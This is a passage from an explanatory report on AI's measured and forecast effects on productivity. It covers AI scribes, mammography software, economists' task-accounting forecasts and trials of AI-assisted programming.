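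Limited use explains part of the gap between 69% and 10%. Only about a third of the clinicians used the scribe in at least half of their visits, and those clinicians saved 27 minutes of documentation. They had chosen to use it more, so they may have been the people it suited best.

A randomised trial gives a rough estimate of how much of the shortfall was due to limited use. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual methods for two months. Doctors with a scribe called Nabla used it in about 30% of visits, and their time per note fell by 9.5% compared with the control group. If their other notes took as long as they would have anyway, the scribe saved about 32% of the time on each note it drafted, which is still less than half the saving in the simulation.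 Doctors used the other scribe, Microsoft's DAX, slightly more often, but it made no significant difference.

The savings were small in absolute terms. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, doctors using Nabla cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, from four and a half minutes, but the control group also cut theirs by 18 seconds. Timing only the Nabla users would have made the software's effect look nearly twice as large as it was.

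Clinicians who were keen to use a scribe did better. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) covers 66 practitioners at the University of Wisconsin who had all said they were willing to use one. They typically used it for about 71% of their notes and saved about 20 minutes per eight-hour day. The apparent saving in after-hours work was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed extreme values.

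Writing notes took up too little of these clinicians' time for even a perfect scribe to transform their output. For every eight hours of appointments, clinicians in the five health systems worked at least 11.5 hours, including time spent in the record outside scheduled hours. Notes took 2.7 of those hours, or 23%. If a scribe had written every note instantly, and the clinicians had spent all the saved time seeing patients in the usual way, they could have seen 30% more patients. They actually saved 13 minutes, about 2% of their working time, which is close to the 1.7% increase in visits. The match may be a coincidence, since the true increase could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.6% to 2.9%.

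Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the time saved on notes answering messages and reviewing records, much as office workers used time saved on typing to produce more documents. None of the health systems required clinicians to book more patients. The extra visits brought in an estimated $167 per clinician per month, before subtracting the cost of the software.

AI scribes may save more money by replacing other ways of taking notes than by giving doctors a few extra minutes. Afshar and Baumann say that as AI scribes spread, the number of Wisconsin practitioners who used virtual scribes, usually people who take notes remotely, fell from 250 to 35, and costs fell by $4.4 million. Doctors may also value AI scribes for benefits that visit counts don't measure. In the Los Angeles trial, burnout scores improved by about 7% with each product, even though one of them saved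 no measurable time.

### Software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms

Electronic health records spread slowly, and their benefits were hard to find. By contrast, computer-aided detection for mammograms, the X-rays used to screen women for breast cancer, spread quickly through American clinics. The software searched each image for patterns such as tiny specks of calcium or dense patches, and marked them. The radiologist then decided whether each mark deserved a closer look.

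The US Food and Drug Administration approved the technology in 1998. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes the early supporting evidence as laboratory studies that measured how many cancers the programs marked on selected images. These studies tested whether the software could mark a cancer, but not whether radiologists using it would find more cancers when screening thousands of mostly healthy women.

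*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection* tested 19 radiologists on 120 cases, 31 of them from women whose cancer had appeared after an apparently clear mammogram. With detection software, the radiologists caught 42% of these cancers instead of 32%. But they also wanted to recall 24% of the healthy women for more tests, up from 17%. The software had marked something in 82% of the healthy cases.

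About a quarter of the women in that set had cancer, compared with about five in every 1,000 in ordinary American screening. Lehman and colleagues took the most optimistic estimate, that the software helps radiologists find 20% more cancers, and calculated that in ordinary screening it would reveal about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. The radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

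In 2001 radiologists used the software for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare began to pay more for mammograms read with it in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. The software cost more than $400 million a year. Its rapid spread shows that clinics responded to the payment, but is weak evidence about whether the software worked.

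Two large studies tested it in ordinary clinics. In 2007 Fenton, Taplin and Carney published results for 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities, seven of which introduced the software during the study. Lehman and colleagues later examined 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women, read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers the radiologist flagged, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist cleared. The recall rates are calculated from the other published figures. The 2007 columns compare the seven facilities before and after they introduced the software.

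| | 2007, without | 2007, with | 2015, without | 2015, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Recalls per 1,000 mammograms, approximately | 101 | 131 | 90 | 88 |

In the first study, radiologists recalled about 30 more women per 1,000 after getting the software and performed almost 20% more biopsies, but found practically no more cancers. The rise in sensitivity was too small to distinguish from chance. In the second, the extra recalls had disappeared, but the software still brought no benefit. Radiologists may have learned to ignore most of the marks, which would explain both results.

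Inexperience does not explain the failure, because the result was the same when Lehman and colleagues left out each radiologist's first year with the software. They also studied 107 radiologists who worked both with and without it. These radiologists caught 83.3% of cancers with the software and 89.6% without. People who trust the software may look less carefully where it has marked nothing. But the figure without the software probably rests on only about 230 cancers, and the researchers advise caution.

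Neither study was a randomised trial, and some evidence was more favourable. *Breast screening trial favors computer-aided detection* (Diagnostic Imaging, 2008) reports that, across nearly a quarter of a million mammograms, one radiologist with the software found a larger share of cancers than two radiologists without it. *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) reports a randomised trial with 31,057 women in England, where two people normally read each mammogram. One reader with the software found virtually as many cancers as two readers.

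The English result suggests that American clinics had little to gain from the way they used the software. They normally had only one radiologist read each mammogram, so the software could not replace a second. The radiologist still had to examine the whole image and then check the software's marks as well, so it saved her no time. Clinics adopted the software, but the accuracy seen in the laboratory did not carry over to daily work.

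### The MASAI trial in Sweden

More recent programs learn from large collections of mammograms to recognize images likely to show cancer. Swedish researchers tested one of them in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. For half the women, two radiologists read each examination as usual. For the other half, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

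Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. The reading workload fell by 44%. If about a tenth of examinations score 10, the average woman's images need 1.1 readings instead of 2, a reduction of 45%, so the sorting explains essentially all of the saving. The 44% is a reduction in the number of readings, so the time saved would be smaller if radiologists took longer over each one.

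Radiologists found the extra cancers while recalling only slightly more women. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists recalled 2.2% of those in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, which cover interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening is due. These are a stricter test, because a program that only finds more harmless cancers will not reduce them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could easily be chance, but the researchers had aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did. Sensitivity was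 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

These rates imply that radiologists in the AI group found about 75 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared before the next screening. Many of the other additional cancers were probably early ones that the next screening would have caught. Some may never have made the woman ill, and finding those does harm, because doctors will usually treat them. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from the next round of screening would help settle this, because fewer cancers should turn up then if AI support found them early.

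The failure of computer-aided detection in American clinics was therefore a poor guide to what later software could do. But the way the software was used had also changed. In American clinics, the older programs only added marks for radiologists to check. In MASAI, the software was used to select which images needed a second reader, so it could reduce their work. Gilbert and colleagues had already shown in 2008 that even the older kind of software could replace a second reader. A clinic that has always used one radiologist per mammogram has no second readings to remove, so it cannot expect the Swedish system to cut its readings by 44%.

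The software has also improved since the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found, the share stayed at about 45%.

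Whether patients benefit from the lighter workload depends on what radiologists do with the time they save. Jessie Gommers, the lead author, told reporters that radiologists could turn to other clinical tasks and perhaps shorten waiting times, according to AJMC's *Change is Coming*. A hospital could check this by comparing how long women wait for a diagnosis before and after it introduces the software.

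## How forecasts of AI's effect on productivity are calculated

RAND forecast the savings from electronic records by scaling up early users' results to the whole country. Most economists who forecast AI's effect on productivity do something similar, which Haskel and Corrado call "task accounting". They estimate which tasks AI will affect and how much it will save on each, then add up the savings. Published forecasts for the next decade range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra annual growth in output per hour. The lowest figure would be hard to detect in American statistics, while the highest would more than double the recent growth rate of 2.2%.

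### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten published the rule for adding up the savings in 1978:

TFP gain = share of the economy's costs in the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

Suppose drafting contracts accounts for 2% of all costs and AI makes it 10% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output for 0.2% less, so total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 0.2%. The forecaster does not need to know who uses the contracts or what for.

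*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) notes that the rule works for many kinds of economy if firms already use their labour and equipment efficiently and the savings are small. The rule is much less reliable if AI makes some tasks ten times cheaper.

### Acemoglu's forecast

The best-known low forecast comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first appeared as a draft in April 2024. He multiplied four numbers:

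0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

The first number is the share of tasks, weighted by their part in GDP, that are "exposed" to AI, meaning that a language model could significantly reduce the time they take. The second is the fraction of those tasks that firms will find worth automating within ten years. This fraction comes from a study of computer vision, which found that AI would pay for itself in only 23% of the tasks it could do. Multiplying the two numbers gives a forecast that AI will affect 4.6% of the economy's tasks.

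The 27% is the saving in labour costs on each affected task. Acemoglu got it by averaging the results of two experiments, one with professionals doing writing tasks (40%) and one with customer service staff (14%). The last number is labour's share of costs, which he included because he assumed that AI saves nothing on buildings or equipment. With a labour share of 57%, the formula gives the draft's slightly higher result, which Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes as "no more than a 0.71% increase".

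A gain of 0.66% over a decade is about 0.07 percentage points a year, which is smaller than the usual revisions to national productivity figures. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and to mark as right or wrong. He expected AI to save less on tasks where the right decision depends on the circumstances.

### Why Aghion and Bunel's forecast is ten times as large

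Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two sets of inputs. The last column of the table below starts from Acemoglu's 0.66% and replaces his inputs one after another.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain after the change |
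|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

Exposure makes the largest difference to the forecasts, and it is also Aghion and Bunel's least well-supported estimate. Their 60% figure comes from a study that rated the abilities each job requires instead of its individual tasks. This broad definition includes a lot of work that AI helps with only slightly, but the formula applies the same 40% saving to all of it. If AI saved 40% on the narrower 20% of tasks and only 10% on the other 40% of tasks, the average saving would be 20% and the forecast would fall by half.

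They have a better case on the second input. Acemoglu's figure of 23% assumes that the price of AI stays constant for ten years, but computing costs had been falling by about 22% a year. At that rate, half of the computer-vision tasks would be worth automating within a decade, and 80% would be if costs fell by 50% a year. Neither figure applies well to chatbots, which a firm can often use without building a special system for each task.

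For the third input, Aghion and Bunel added an experiment in which programmers' productivity rose 56%, which Acemoglu had left out because the task was so narrow. They also used a later result for the customer service staff, whose gain had grown to about 25% after some months. Their forecast was 0.07 percentage points a year when they combined all the lowest values they found plausible, and 1.24 when they combined all the highest.

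Aghion and Bunel also tried a method that does not use the formula. Annual labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe during the electrification of the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s, so they suggested that AI might add a similar amount. This assumes that each technology caused the whole increase. Oliner and Sichel attributed about two-thirds of the American increase to information technology, which would reduce the 0.8 points to roughly 0.5. The timing is also doubtful. Electricity took about 30 years to raise productivity, and Aghion and Bunel expected results from AI within a few years because they counted from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent. Counting from the first popular chatbots would put the results in the 2050s.

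### Anthropic's estimate from conversations

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, based its forecast on conversations from its own users. In November 2025 it used Claude to estimate, from 100,000 of these conversations, how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with it. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%, a productivity ratio of 5:1.

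Anthropic weighted the savings by wages and by the time each occupation spends on each task. It assumed that tasks missing from the sample would see no gain and that the whole economy would adopt AI within ten years. It calculated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 18% over the decade. Anthropic measured gains in logarithms, and the logarithm of a 5:1 ratio is 1.6, so an 18% gain implies that the affected tasks made up roughly 11% of paid work. That share is little more than twice Acemoglu's 4.6%, so most of the difference between the two forecasts comes from the saving per task.

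The 5:1 ratio is hard to trust, partly because Claude had no data on how long people spent checking and correcting its work after the conversation ended. Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks, and they correlated with the actual times almost as well as the developers' own estimates did (0.44 versus 0.50). But this tested only whether Claude could tell long tasks from short ones, not whether it could estimate how much time AI had saved.

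In a later report, Anthropic allowed for tasks on which Claude failed, and its forecast fell from 1.8 points to about 1.0. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* gives a range of 1.0 to 1.2. Failures lower the forecast because somebody still has to do the work. Suppose an hour's task takes 12 minutes with AI, but one attempt in three fails and the person has to redo it by hand. The average time is then 32 minutes, and the ratio of time without AI to time with it drops from 5:1 to 1.9:1.

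### The forecasts in the same units

Some forecasters report AI's effect on TFP, some on labour productivity and some on GDP. When AI raises TFP, equipment becomes more profitable and firms buy more of it, so output per hour eventually rises by more than TFP does. Forecasters often convert a TFP gain into a labour productivity gain by dividing it by labour's share of income, about 0.6. *Miracle or Myth*, a study from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives main estimates of 0.25 to 0.6 points for TFP, equivalent to 0.4 to 0.9 points for labour productivity. Over short periods, TFP and labour productivity growth can differ much more. Luck, in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, reports that labour productivity grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, while TFP, adjusted for how hard firms were working their staff and equipment,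 grew by 0.07%.

According to MIT Sloan, the investment bank Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that AI would raise world GDP by 7% over ten years. The bank also forecast labour productivity gains of about 1.5 points a year. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues at the OECD (2025) made separate calculations for different sectors and for slow, medium and fast adoption. They estimated gains of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year for the G7 countries whose industries can use AI most. In a newer version for 65 American industries, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) estimated gains of up to 0.9 points in total factor productivity.

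Korinek and colleagues, writing for Anthropic's research institute in September 2026, offered three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In July 2026, Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economic adviser, told the Chinese business news service Yicai that he expected American labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year (Feng, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, "Has AI really raised productivity?"). He dismissed the 10% growth that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

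| Forecast | Period | Published figure | Extra labour productivity growth, points a year | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 10 years | TFP up 0.66% in total | 0.1 | AI affects 4.6% of tasks and saves 27% of their labour cost |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 10 years | 1.5 points of labour productivity | 1.5 | Widespread adoption |
| Aghion and Bunel | 10 years | 0.68 points of TFP | 1.1 | AI affects 30% of tasks and saves 40% |
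| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 | 10 years | 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity | 0.4–1.3 | Slow to fast adoption |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026 | 10 years | Up to 0.9 points of TFP | Up to 1.5 | Separate gains for 65 American industries |
| Anthropic, first estimate | 10 years | 1.8 points of labour productivity | 1.8 | Everyone adopts AI; models stay as in 2025; no failures |
| Anthropic, with failures | 10 years | 1.0 points of labour productivity | 1.0 | As above, but some tasks fail |
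| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2024–2030 | TFP up 0.7% in total | 0.3 | AI does 4% of tasks, with a 35% gain on each |
| Same, substantial | 2024–2030 | TFP up 3.1% in total | 1.5 | 12% of tasks, 57% gain |
| Same, extreme | 2024–2030 | TFP up 13.4% in total | 6.1 | 30% of tasks, 123% gain |
| Jason Furman | Not given | Growth rises from 1.5% to 2.5% | 1.0 at most | His own judgement |

For the three scenarios, the fourth column uses their GDP and unemployment figures instead of the usual conversion, and assumes that each employed person works the same hours. Nearly all of the divergence comes after 2027, so the averages don't show how sudden the change is. In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15.4% a year by 2030.

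Furman's forecast of 2.5% annual growth in American labour productivity is only slightly higher than the 2.2% a year averaged since the end of 2019. He told Feng that AI had probably added about half a point in total since 2019, so he expects most of its effect to come later.

Surveys give lower growth forecasts than some models. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed five groups, including academic economists, employees of AI companies and the general public. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but GDP growth of only 2.5% a year. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save, then ran the answers through their model, which gave a median GDP growth of 5.3%. People apparently expect less growth when asked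 about it directly than their views on AI imply, perhaps because they allow for obstacles that the model omits.

### What the formula leaves out

Hulten's formula would have given bad forecasts for electric motors and for Boeing's digital design of the 777, because the main savings came in tasks that the new tool did not perform. Task accounting cannot easily include such savings.

The calculation also omits products that nobody could make before. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover all of AI's economic effects but excludes the most important ones. This is a fair criticism of the paper's claimed scope, although a forecaster who includes unknown products has to guess their value.

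Firms' spending on training and reorganisation lowers the gain from AI at first, but the formula includes only the saving, not this spending. Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London includes investment in software, data and other non-physical assets in his estimates. According to MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute that hosted a talk by him, his central estimate is that AI will add up to 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

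Machines also keep improving after a firm adopts them. Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm should switch a task from people to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The saving comes later, as the machine improves faster than people do, by at least 3 percentage points a year in their historical data. After ten years at that pace, the task would cost about 26% less than if people had kept doing it, close to Acemoglu's 27%, and the saving would keep growing.

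Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb as their example of a technology that stops adding to growth once everyone has adopted it. They contrast it with the dynamo, which led to many further inventions, and the microscope, which helped scientists make discoveries. If AI resembles the dynamo or the microscope, a forecast based on today's tasks will miss much of its effect after the first decade.

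### Tasks that remain hard to automate

Large savings create a different problem for the formula. If AI cuts the cost of 20% of an economy's tasks by 90%, for example, the productivity gain depends on how easily people can use more of those tasks in place of the others.

If AI cut the price of 20% of tasks to a tenth, the rise in output would depend on how much more people used those tasks. If the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, as in the formula for a partial speed-up, output rises by 22%. If people use ten times as much of the cheaper tasks, so that spending on each task stays the same, output rises by 58%. Korinek and colleagues assume something in between, which gives 34%. On their assumption, output would rise by only 56% even if those tasks became free, because the other 80% would still need labour and equipment.

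Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". They would lower Anthropic's first estimate. If 11% of work becomes five times as fast and tasks must stay in fixed proportions, output per hour rises by about 10% over the decade instead of 18%, before any allowance for failures.

Whole industries can also be weak links that limit overall productivity growth. If AI makes legal advice cheap but doesn't change nursing, a growing share of spending will go to nursing, where productivity is hardly rising. This is called the Baumol effect, and Filippucci and colleagues include it in their model.

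### Models with explosive growth

Some economists think growth could accelerate without limit if AI took over research. Better technology would raise output, the extra output would pay for more AI systems to do research, and their research would improve technology further.

The feedback between research and economic growth speeds up or dies out depending on how much new knowledge extra research produces. Korinek and colleagues use evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, which implies that 10% more research eventually yields about 3.5% more knowledge. If the economy then produces 3.5% more and spends 3.5% more on research, the next round adds only about 1.2% to knowledge, and the effect soon fades. Growth explodes only if each round is at least as large as the one before. This could happen if new knowledge also made AI researchers much better and cheaper, so that a small discovery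 led to a large increase in research.

Korinek and colleagues leave out some of this feedback, and say that their model therefore cannot produce the explosive growth found in work by Aghion, Jones and Jones or by Davidson and others. They also assume that physical work, such as running experiments, continues to slow research. Even in their extreme scenario, AI's help with research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, which they regard as a lower bound.

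The extreme scenario's 15% growth comes almost entirely from the assumption that AI does 30% of the economy's tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like* suggests that self-improving AI would probably be the cause of such a scenario. Rapid improvement in one field, as in chip making in the 1990s, may not be enough to make the whole economy grow that fast. AI would also have to spread to far more kinds of work, including physical work.

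### Inputs that look too high or too low

Estimates of savings per task are probably too high when they come from experiments or conversations with a chatbot. AI scribes saved much less time in clinics than in simulated visits, partly because many clinicians seldom used them. A forecast that multiplies a simulated saving by the number of people with access will therefore overstate both the saving and the number of users. Anthropic's assumption that everyone will adopt AI within ten years also looks optimistic. At the aerospace company Harris studied, about half of the trained designers seldom or never used computer-aided design.

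The formula also counts all the time saved as a reduction in costs, although offices that got word processors spent much of that time writing more drafts and reports.

Other inputs are probably too low because they describe old software. The 20% exposure figure dates from 2023, and the experiments behind the 27% and 40% savings all used models from that year or earlier. In Anthropic's data from November 2025, models completed about half of the tasks that would have taken a person three and a half hours, in a single attempt without further help. Newer models have since replaced them. The chatbots of 2023 may be as poor a guide to AI in the 2030s as the early mammography software was to later programs.

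Korinek and colleagues provide a rough check on Acemoglu's figure of 4.6% of tasks. They estimate that by mid-2026, about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, AI could help with 14% of the economy's tasks and people used it about 10% of the time in those tasks, so AI was involved in 1.4% of all work. If use kept growing at the same pace, AI would be involved in roughly 4% of work after ten years, close to what Acemoglu assumed. But new technologies usually spread faster after a slow start, and Korinek and colleagues call their 14% conservative, so Acemoglu's figure is more likely too low than too high.

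## What AI has done to productivity at work so far

Most of the forecasts depend on experiments with AI models from 2023 or earlier. Researchers have since followed programmers using much newer models for months at a time, and asked thousands of executives what AI has done for their firms. Some programmers now get far more done, but most executives have yet to see a difference. AI's contribution to national productivity growth is too small to separate from ordinary errors in the figures.

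### Experiments on single tasks

Acemoglu's figure of 14% for customer service staff comes from a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of support agents at a large software company. In 2020 and 2021 the company gave its agents an assistant that used a language model older than ChatGPT to suggest replies in customer chats. Kikuchi (2026) notes in *The Innovation Tax* that the less experienced agents gained most. The suggestions probably passed on what good agents already knew, so newcomers had more to learn from them. The tool also covered a large share of the job, because support agents spend most of the day answering customers.

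Most of the later evidence is about programmers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that in randomised trials, programmers using early coding tools finished set tasks 21% to 56% faster. But METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, got a very different result between February and June 2025. It recruited experienced programmers who were working on their own open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to write. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI.

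The programmers expected AI to make them about 24% faster. Instead, tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the programmers still believed it was speeding them up. The true slowdown could plausibly have been between 2% and 39%.

This result is now out of date. METR called it a snapshot of AI in early 2025, and the models improved quickly afterwards. METR also estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Dubach compares its estimates of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The test tasks are tidier than most real work, so a twelvefold increase in task length does not mean that programmers got twelve times as much help. Still, a tool that can work alone on a job that would take a person a day and a half, without new instructions every hour, is very different from what programmers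 had in early 2025.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks now took 18% less time with AI. For the 47 new recruits, the reduction was 4%. The plausible range ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the first group, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the second, so neither result was statistically significant.

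METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back certain tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

A few such tasks can make a big difference. Suppose a programmer has nine small tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and one large task that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. If he submits only the small ones, the researchers will measure a saving of 5%. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts his time by about half, from 38 hours to 19.1. But without AI he might never have attempted the large task, in which case the 18 hours saved on it overstate what AI was worth to him.

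METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some programmers from taking part. Others ran several AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they could not say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up had grown. No published randomised trial appears to cover the agents of late 2026.

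METR (2026) also ran surveys, which are cheap but rely on people's own estimates. In early 2026, technical workers thought that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable (VibecodedThis, *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*). METR warns that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In the 2025 trial, programmers were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

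The amount of code AI writes is also a poor guide to how much it raises productivity. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to 80 million open-source contributions. By December 2024, AI was writing about 30% of American programmers' new Python functions (short blocks of code). Yet programmers who went from using no AI to using it for about that share of their functions made only 2.4% more contributions.

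These findings are compatible if programmers spend little of their time writing functions. For example, if a programmer spends 10% of the week writing functions and AI writes 30% of them instantly, the programmer saves 3% of the week. Daniotti and colleagues think errors in their classifier probably made the estimated effect too small. Their data also end before agents became common, and agents can test and correct code as well as write it.

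### A company that tried to double its programmers' output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the shared code. The company let its engineers use as much AI as they wanted.

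He and colleagues studied the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output had roughly doubled by the tenth month after the announcement. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then developers mostly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

To estimate how much of this change was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then adjusted for changes among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. If a new user's output rose by 30% while those colleagues' output rose by 10%, the method would attribute an increase of about 18% to AI, since 1.3/1.1 is about 1.18.

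In a study of one company by He and colleagues, a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and the gain grew with further use to about 46% by April 2026. A further increase reached all developers at the same time, early in 2026. Better models might explain it, but so might other changes across the company, so the study's estimate of AI's total effect ranges from 1.5 to 2.09 times the old output.

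Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output by the ninth month, while light users gained nothing, but a developer with a lot of code to write will also use more AI. When the researchers compared users only with people who had not started yet, the average gain since starting fell to between 14% and 18% and was no longer statistically significant. They think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. They also cite a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who produced about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most, though engineers may use more AI in weeks when they have more code to write.

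Programmers do not seem to have raised their number of pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces, which is an easy way to meet a target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes increased faster than the total, so the extra work was not mainly routine. Longer hours accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The extra lines do not necessarily mean that the company got more useful software, since AI can write more code than a job needs.

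Reviewing became the bottleneck. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, partly because it had more developers, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The company dealt with this mainly by letting AI do much of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
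| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of changes had more than tripled, roughly nine times as many now went through without human review. People still reviewed most changes, but they more often approved them without comment. AI-written changes that a human reviewed took about 20% longer to go from first review to approval than the same developer's other work.

An architectural or engineering firm whose senior partner has to sign every design would have to change its rules or accept more risk to save time this way. The software company has seen no obvious harm so far. Its developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, but these data would not include faults that appear only after months or years. The records also do not show whether customers got twice as much of what they wanted.

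Most firms should expect smaller gains than this company, which sold software, was enthusiastic about AI and had started much of its code recently. After its developers started using AI, their output rose by 44% in code begun since 2022 but by only 12% in older code, and the smaller rise could have been chance. METR's trial in early 2025 also involved mature projects, which may help explain why its programmers did so badly. The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, which is still little compared with a programmer's monthly pay.

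### How many people use AI at work, and for how long

*AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 had used AI by late 2024. AI had spread faster than personal computers or the internet had at a similar stage. But the Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom told the Chinese news service Yicai in July 2026 that people used AI more often outside work than at work, whereas computers had spread through workplaces first.

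Estimates for firms vary widely. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The paper also gives the results of a regular US Census Bureau survey of businesses.

| Who | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American businesses, Census Bureau | February 2024 | 5% use AI |
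| American businesses, Census Bureau | December 2025 | 18% use AI |
| American firms, executives' survey | November 2025 | 78% use AI |
| Firms in all four countries, executives' survey | Winter 2025–26 | 69% use AI |
| Executives in all four countries | Winter 2025–26 | 1.5 hours of use a week |
| American employees | December 2025 | 1.8 hours of use a week |

The gap between 18% and 78% probably comes mostly from differences in the questions asked and the mix of firms surveyed. Yotzov and colleagues counted several kinds of technology as AI, including robotics and image processing. Small firms use AI less than large ones, and most American businesses are very small. In the Census Bureau's 2024 data, the firms that used AI made up 5% of businesses but employed 9% of workers.

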